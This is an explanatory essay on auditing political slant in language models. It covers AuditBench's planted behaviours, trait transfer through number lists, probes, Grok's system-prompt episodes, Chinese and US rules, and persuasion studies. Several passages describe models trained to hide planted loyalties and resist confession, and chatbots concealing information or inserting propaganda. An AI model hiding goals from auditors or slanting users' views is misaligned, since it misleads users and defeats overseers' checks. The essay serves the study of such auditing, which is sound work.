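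Such contests are hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors can't audit the same model twice without already knowing the answer, and that their skills vary. One solution is to automate the auditor and build many more flawed models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. Asking the models directly does not reveal the behaviour.

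The results are fairly encouraging for people who can only send prompts, because the most effective tools Sheshadri and colleagues gave their automated investigator used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. But success depended heavily on how they planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession also made detection harder. If a method catches 80% of the slants planted one way, that figure may be a poor guide to its success on slants planted another way.

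### Traits that pass through numbers

Anthropic's teams could find the source of the flaw because the training documents discussed it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where reading the data would reveal nothing. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with, say, cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone (as recounted in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). The lists never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes acquired the teacher's preference for them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

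An auditor who saw only the teacher's number lists would have judged the teacher normal, so innocuous answers on one task are poor evidence that a model is neutral on others. The cause of the student's trait would also be hard to trace, because its fine-tuning data contains only numbers. If a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model, its model could acquire a trait in this way without either company noticing. However, the student's trait was easy to see in its own outputs when it was asked about animals.

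It isn't clear how widely this applies. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, the effect may be less of a concern for developers who retrain the whole network. The GPT results can't easily settle the question, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A political outlook is also a much more complex trait than a fondness for cats, and may pass between models less readily.

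### Probes and what they measure

An auditor with the weights might hope to skip the outputs and read a model's politics from its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts some property from those numbers. For *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), the researcher gave open models the opening of a statement by each member of the 116th US Congress, ending with the words "said that". Zhang recorded the activations at that point, $x_i$ for member $i$, and looked for the weights $w$ that best predicted the member's position $y_i$ on a left-right scale based on votes in Congress:

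$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_i \left(y_i - w^\top x_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples.

A probe works even when the model would refuse to give an opinion, but this one measures where the model places named politicians, not which of them it favours. Its labels come from votes in Congress, which follow party lines so closely that the probe may partly have learned to recognise Democrats and Republicans. Zhang notes that critics think such scores miss populism and the mixed views of the public.

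Zhang fitted a separate probe to each of the model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, and kept the probes that predicted best on a set of validation examples. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so some probes will do well partly by luck, and the selected probes' scores on those examples overstate how well they would do on new ones.

Zhang's main check was to push the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote and see whether its behaviour changed. Zhang reports that it did, most consistently when the model had to judge political bias in text. The effect on simulated votes was lopsided, which Zhang attributes to post-training. This is good evidence that the direction can influence answers, but it doesn't show that the direction slants them when nobody intervenes. Researchers also have to score the altered answers to tell whether the push worked,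 so the check depends on the same output-scoring methods that probes were supposed to improve on.

Models with a planted slant offer a more independent test of a probe. If the probe measures political lean, it should use answers to ordinary policy questions that name no politician to place Wachter and colleagues' liberal Llama to the left of the original and their conservative one to the right. A probe that only tracks who is speaking would give all three similar scores.

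### From crude slants to subtle ones

Tests with planted slants are most informative when an audit fails them. An audit that can't detect a model deliberately made to endorse the chemtrail conspiracy theory is unlikely to detect a slight preference for one side's tax policy. Passing is weaker evidence that an audit can detect natural slants, because most planted slants are large and differ from natural ones in other ways too.

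The size of a slant, by itself, strongly affects how many answers an auditor needs to detect it. Suppose she wants an 80% chance of detecting a change in the share of left-leaning answers, at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. She needs roughly 20 answers from each version of the model if a planted slant raises that share from 50% to 90%, but nearly 1,600 from each if natural drift raises it from 50% to 55%. A method that has caught every planted slant with 20 answers per version could therefore easily miss the drift.

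A natural slant may also vary by topic, as it did for the models that looked centre-left on Dutch economics but fairly traditional on Dutch culture. It usually has many causes, and there is no earlier, unslanted copy of the model to compare against. A planted slant tends to have one cause and a known starting point, which makes it useful as a test but also unlike a natural slant.

Researchers can narrow the gap by planting weaker slants. Waight and colleagues saved copies of their model at regular intervals as they trained it on more scripted news, from no articles to 64,000. An auditor could test her method on a series like this without knowing which copy is which, and report the smallest number of articles at which she reliably detects the slant. She could repeat the test with slants planted by demonstration, since a method that detects one kind well may barely detect the other.

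## People, rules and products around the model

Researchers who plant a slant in a model know where it came from, but a commercial chatbot's slant could come from any of hundreds of decisions, many of them made without politics in mind. Examples include which websites to leave out of the training data, how to instruct the raters, and what to add to the system prompt after bad press. Some of these decisions are documented, and auditors can sometimes use those records to identify a cause that they couldn't identify from any number of outputs.

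### What companies write down

| Decision | What outsiders may be able to read | What outputs alone could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | A summary in a model or data card | Lopsided answers, but not whether the data caused them |
| Choice of raters | Occasional descriptions of who they were | A resemblance to some group's views, but not who preferred them |
| Behaviour rules | Published guidelines | Whether the model follows a known rule |
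| System prompt | The full text, from some companies | That answers changed around a certain date |
| Licensing and distribution | Announcements of deals, resellers' terms | Different sources or answers on different routes |

A model card usually describes the training data in general terms. Such a summary doesn't show how much state-scripted news the data contained, even though that news can bias a model's answers.

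OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes its raters in unusual detail. The company hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues later found a liberal lean in models trained on human ratings, but nobody could have worked out from the models' answers that some raters lived in Southeast Asia. The answers also don't show whether the lean came from the raters' own views, from OpenAI's instructions to them, or from how the algorithm extended their choices to new topics.

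Several companies publish rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, for how their models should behave. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, lists some that Anthropic wrote into Claude's system prompt. Under these rules, Claude should avoid giving unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a view so well that its supporters would think the writer shared it.

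Auditors can check a model's outputs against a published rule. In Timoneda's scripted conversations, Claude took a position on abortion far more often with strongly conservative users than with others. The users had pressed for an answer, so this doesn't break the rule about unsolicited opinions, but it is hard to reconcile with treating users even-handedly. When Claude follows the rule, auditors can't tell from its answers whether the system prompt is the cause, because Anthropic also trains it to behave this way.

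Once a model is distributed, people whom the developer may not control can also influence its outputs. A reseller can add its own instructions and filters, and a deal with a publisher may affect which news outlets a chatbot cites. If a deal is announced, an auditor at least knows which outlets to look for.

### Do models take after their creators?

Buyl and colleagues tested the common belief that models share the outlook of the people who build them. They used 19 models from companies in the United States, Europe, China, Russia, Israel and the Arab world. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" and the name of a political figure, rather than asking for its opinion. The prompts covered 3,991 politicians, activists and thinkers, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer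 probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They averaged the ratings for figures with the same political label, such as support for or opposition to the European Union.

Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minorities, and Chinese models were relatively negative about China's critics. Across all the models, prompts in Russian produced more criticism of the West. To show the combined effect of a model's origin and the prompt's language, Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The American group was more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese group mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

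This design resembles ordinary use much more closely than a questionnaire does. But each model rated its own text, so a high rating could come from warm writing or from generous rating of neutral writing. Having one judge rate all the descriptions would have distinguished these two cases.

Buyl and colleagues recorded where the companies were based, not what anyone in them believed, although the study's title says that models reflect "the ideology of their creators". A company's location also affects the laws it must obey, the text it can easily collect, the raters it hires and the customers it wants. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's favoured China and Russia more than Alibaba's did. Buyl and colleagues suggest that the reason may be commercial, since Baidu serves the domestic market and Alibaba wants to do well on international leaderboards.

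The American results also fit the title only partly. Google's model was the most favourable to progressive figures and xAI's the least, as many people would have guessed. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled xAI's, and few people would say those three companies share an ideology. De Bie, one of the researchers, was more careful in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, saying that the models' viewpoints match what people commonly perceive their creators' views to be. The study was not designed to identify causes.

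### Narrowing down the cause

Comparing a model before and after post-training can rule out some explanations. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) makes this comparison for seven small open-weight models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Bladon and Bent described incidents such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, filled in the names of real countries, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which side had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't look like a preference for one country.

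They report the results in log-odds. If $p$ is the probability that the model sides with China, then

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is zero for an even split. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before post-training, equivalent to siding with China 46% of the time, and +2.91 afterwards, equivalent to 95%. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction that Bladon and Bent associated with its maker. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI.

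Six out of seven is suggestive, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. "The maker's direction" also fits Mistral, a French model, only loosely. It counts as a match because post-training turned it against China, but it also ended up unfavourable to France in English and favoured France only when prompted in French. Of the Chinese models, only Qwen clearly favoured China after post-training. When Bladon and Bent let Qwen reason for a sentence or two before choosing, it picked China about as often as the other country, although its probabilities at the moment of choice still favoured China.

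The paper's title is therefore too strong. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that an untuned model may have a preference that a forced choice doesn't reveal. They also can't tell whether a company wanted a patriotic model or trained for helpfulness or caution and got patriotism as a side effect. Qwen even favoured an invented country called Zhaodong over one called Bretherland, which is easier to explain as a learned association than as a rule somebody wrote.

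Timing, like geography, can mislead readers about a company's intentions. Anthropic began training for neutrality in early 2024 but published its even-handedness test in November 2025, a few months after the American order on ideological neutrality and while the White House's AI adviser was accusing the company of liberal bias. The publication date could suggest that the training began in response to this pressure. Roytburg's article misdescribed the timeline and motive, and now carries a correction.

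### Grok's published instructions

In 2025, outsiders were able to trace a political shift in Grok's answers to written instructions because xAI had already published Grok's system prompts. In May, someone at xAI had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok's account on X, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. xAI published the prompts in response, Neowin reported.

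In June 2025, Grok generated an answer for a user stating that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier. Elon Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. The prompt published in early July included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that Grok could substantiate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users soon complained of conservative answers and that the programmer Lucas Hansen blamed the new instructions.

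The New York Times tested that explanation. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, with system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports, for example, that Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it was given the May prompt. With the July prompt, it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents. A business version of Grok that runs without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

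This is much better evidence of a cause than a change in the public product would be, because the reporters could vary the prompt while asking the same questions. It also shows that an instruction's effects can differ greatly from its purpose. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. But FlowingData (2025), a site about data visualisation, notes that answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. An auditor who tested only social issues would have concluded that xAI was pushing Grok to the left.

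The count alone is weak evidence of an overall shift. If each answer were equally likely to move left or right, a split at least as uneven as 22 right and 14 left would still occur about a quarter of the time. Readers also need to know how far each answer moved and how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

The published prompts were incomplete. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said an update had brought back deprecated instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the company said it had run "multiple ablations", removing parts of the prompt to see what changed, and had traced the behaviour to three instructions, including one that told Grok it was not "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

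Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that that sentence does not appear in the history of Grok's published prompts. The Decoder instead linked the outburst to the published instruction about politically incorrect claims. If xAI's account is right, outsiders blamed a similar line because they couldn't see the one responsible. A company that publishes its prompts therefore also needs to show that the published version is the one in use. One way, which Willison recommends, is to publish each prompt automatically when it goes live.

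The evidence of intention also came from people. Musk complained about a particular answer and promised to change it before the new instructions appeared, so somebody at xAI probably meant to shift Grok's answers, though the leftward movement on social issues was presumably unintended.

### What China and the United States accept as proof

Governments can also shape a model's politics, and the two best-known sets of rules rely on very different evidence.

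| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Public AI services, before launch | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Standard | "Core socialist values" | "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" |
| Main evidence | Answers to test questions, plus a keyword library | Documents from the vendor |
| Penalty | No approval for launch | Loss of the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |

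China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require providers to uphold core socialist values and forbid content that endangers national security or undermines national unity. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, explains how providers show that they comply. They submit 2,000 test questions, and the model must either refuse or answer within approved limits for at least 90% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. Providers also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration that China requires before launch.

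This is an output audit with a pass mark, and its weakness is that companies can prepare for it. CEIAS suspects that companies write the harmless questions themselves. If so, they can choose questions about cooking and geometry and pass easily, even if the model refuses reasonable questions about elections. The high refusal rates researchers have measured in Chinese models are compatible with the 5% limit.

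The training may also affect subjects that the rules don't mention. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries other than China, and separately about Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the Chinese Communist Party's leadership and China's commitment to peace. On the ten most sensitive topics, content about China displaced much of the answer in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin ones. The researcher asked each question only once per language and had Claude score the answers. The researcher also used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, and those hosts may add their own instructions.

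CEIAS thinks the regulations are the likely cause. They may well contribute, but they leave companies enough room to produce very different models. All four companies face the same rules, yet in English on those ten topics, Kimi gave such answers 41% of the time and Zhipu's GLM-5 only 8%.

The Chinese government defends the Measures as protecting national security and the public interest while supporting the development of AI. Supporters can add that companies have a numerical target, that the standards also cover discrimination and intellectual property, and that the 5% limit discourages blanket refusals. Critics object to what counts as a correct answer. A model can pass by withholding a true fact that the state wants hidden, so a better score may mean a less informative product. CEIAS cites the Estonian foreign intelligence service, which reported that DeepSeek conceals key information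 and inserts Chinese propaganda when discussing Estonia's security.

The American rules begin with President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under Vought's guidance, agencies must request four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy; a summary card for the model, system or data; materials for users; and a way to report answers that violate the two principles. Agencies may also request other documents, including bias test results. The guidance doesn't set a pass mark or name a required test, and under it agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights where practicable.

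Other parts of the government have since written their own versions. The Department of Energy (2026) made the guidance mandatory in its procurement. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, issued an AI contract clause on 1 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October and included some changes that industry groups had requested, Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Vought's guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued purchasing guidance in late October to support the same two principles. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless his office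 extends it.

Supporters of the order argue that a government should be able to insist on truthful, nonpartisan tools for its own staff. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, describes the guidance as relatively limited, since it bans no model and mainly requires information. Hickok (2026) complains that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and does too little about existing contracts. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the General Services Administration's August draft, which included "unbiased AI principles".

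Buyl and colleagues object to enforced neutrality in general. They consider "neutrality" so poorly defined that governments could abuse it, and would rather have regulators require transparency and prevent monopolies. In practice, the American guidance mostly calls for transparency, but vendors give the documents to agencies, not to the public. Vendors also risk losing a contract under an imprecise standard, which gives them a reason to please whichever administration is in office.

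The ban on encoding partisan judgments exempts those that users can readily see. A company could therefore arguably comply by publishing a slanted system prompt, while a company that hid the same prompt would violate the ban. This makes the rule partly about concealment, which auditors can prove from documents but generally not from outputs.

### Can a slanted chatbot change people's minds?

An audit of a chatbot's answers measures what people read, but finding out how those answers affect their views requires experiments on people.

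In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues reported some of the largest such experiments. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

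These chatbots had instructions to persuade, so the results show what a deliberately partisan product could do in one conversation. Potter and colleagues had studied something closer to ordinary use in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), where 935 registered American voters discussed politics with one of three models without instructions to persuade. After five exchanges, about 20% of Trump's supporters had reduced their support for him. But lowering a rating is a much smaller change than changing a vote, and some people give a different rating when asked again.

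Writing assistants can influence people who never ask for political information. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to favour one side. Those who used the assistant were about twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side as those who wrote without it, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards that side.

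The influence can also be cultural. In an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant's suggestions made Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. Indians kept about 25% of the suggestions and Americans about 19%, but the Indians had to change more of them and saved less time overall. This didn't require a political aim, because the assistant offered the phrases with the highest predicted probability, and for an Indian writer describing a festival, those were often Western. The experiment was small and covered short essays, and it doesn't show whether people's style changes when they write without the assistant.

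### Small slants and rare ones

The number of people affected depends heavily on how researchers define political use. The Princeton team that audited ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms cites two surveys of American adults. Pew found that 8% had used AI for election information, while the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center found 40%. There are about 270 million American adults, so the range is roughly 22 million to 108 million people. Neither figure necessarily includes people who only saw an AI summary above their search results. In a Pew survey, 65% of Americans said they see these summaries at least sometimes.

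A small effect can matter at that scale. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a slanted chatbot causes one in 200 of its users to switch from one candidate to the other. If 8% of voters use it, 0.04% of all votes change. The margin moves by twice that, 0.08 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If 40% of voters use it, the margin moves by 0.4 points, enough to decide a very close race. Campaigns, friends and rival chatbots may push the same voters in other directions.

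An auditor has to average many answers to detect a small slant, because no single answer would look wrong. The effect of memory in the Princeton audit was 0.10 standard deviations, which is about as hard to detect as a drift from 50% to 55% left-leaning answers. Detecting an effect that small takes nearly 1,600 answers in each of two independent sets. Comparing answers for the same users with memory on and off, as the Princeton team did, reduces the number needed.

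Averages are a poor way to find large slants that seldom occur. If one answer in 1,000 is slanted by three points and the rest are balanced, the average moves by 0.003 points, which nobody would notice. The auditor has to count extreme answers instead. Two of the Princeton audit's 576 answers about how to vote were outright recommendations, a rate of about 0.35%. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.04% and 1.3%. If 22 million people each asked one such question and the audit's participants were typical, between about 9,000 and 275,000 people would receive a recommendation. Both recommendations came with memory on, but if memory made no difference, this would still happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

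User reports can help with these rare cases, since people are likely to notice when a chatbot tells them how to vote. American agencies must now give their staff a way to report such answers. But user reports will do little to reveal a slight preference for one side's arguments, because each user has only their own conversations to judge from.
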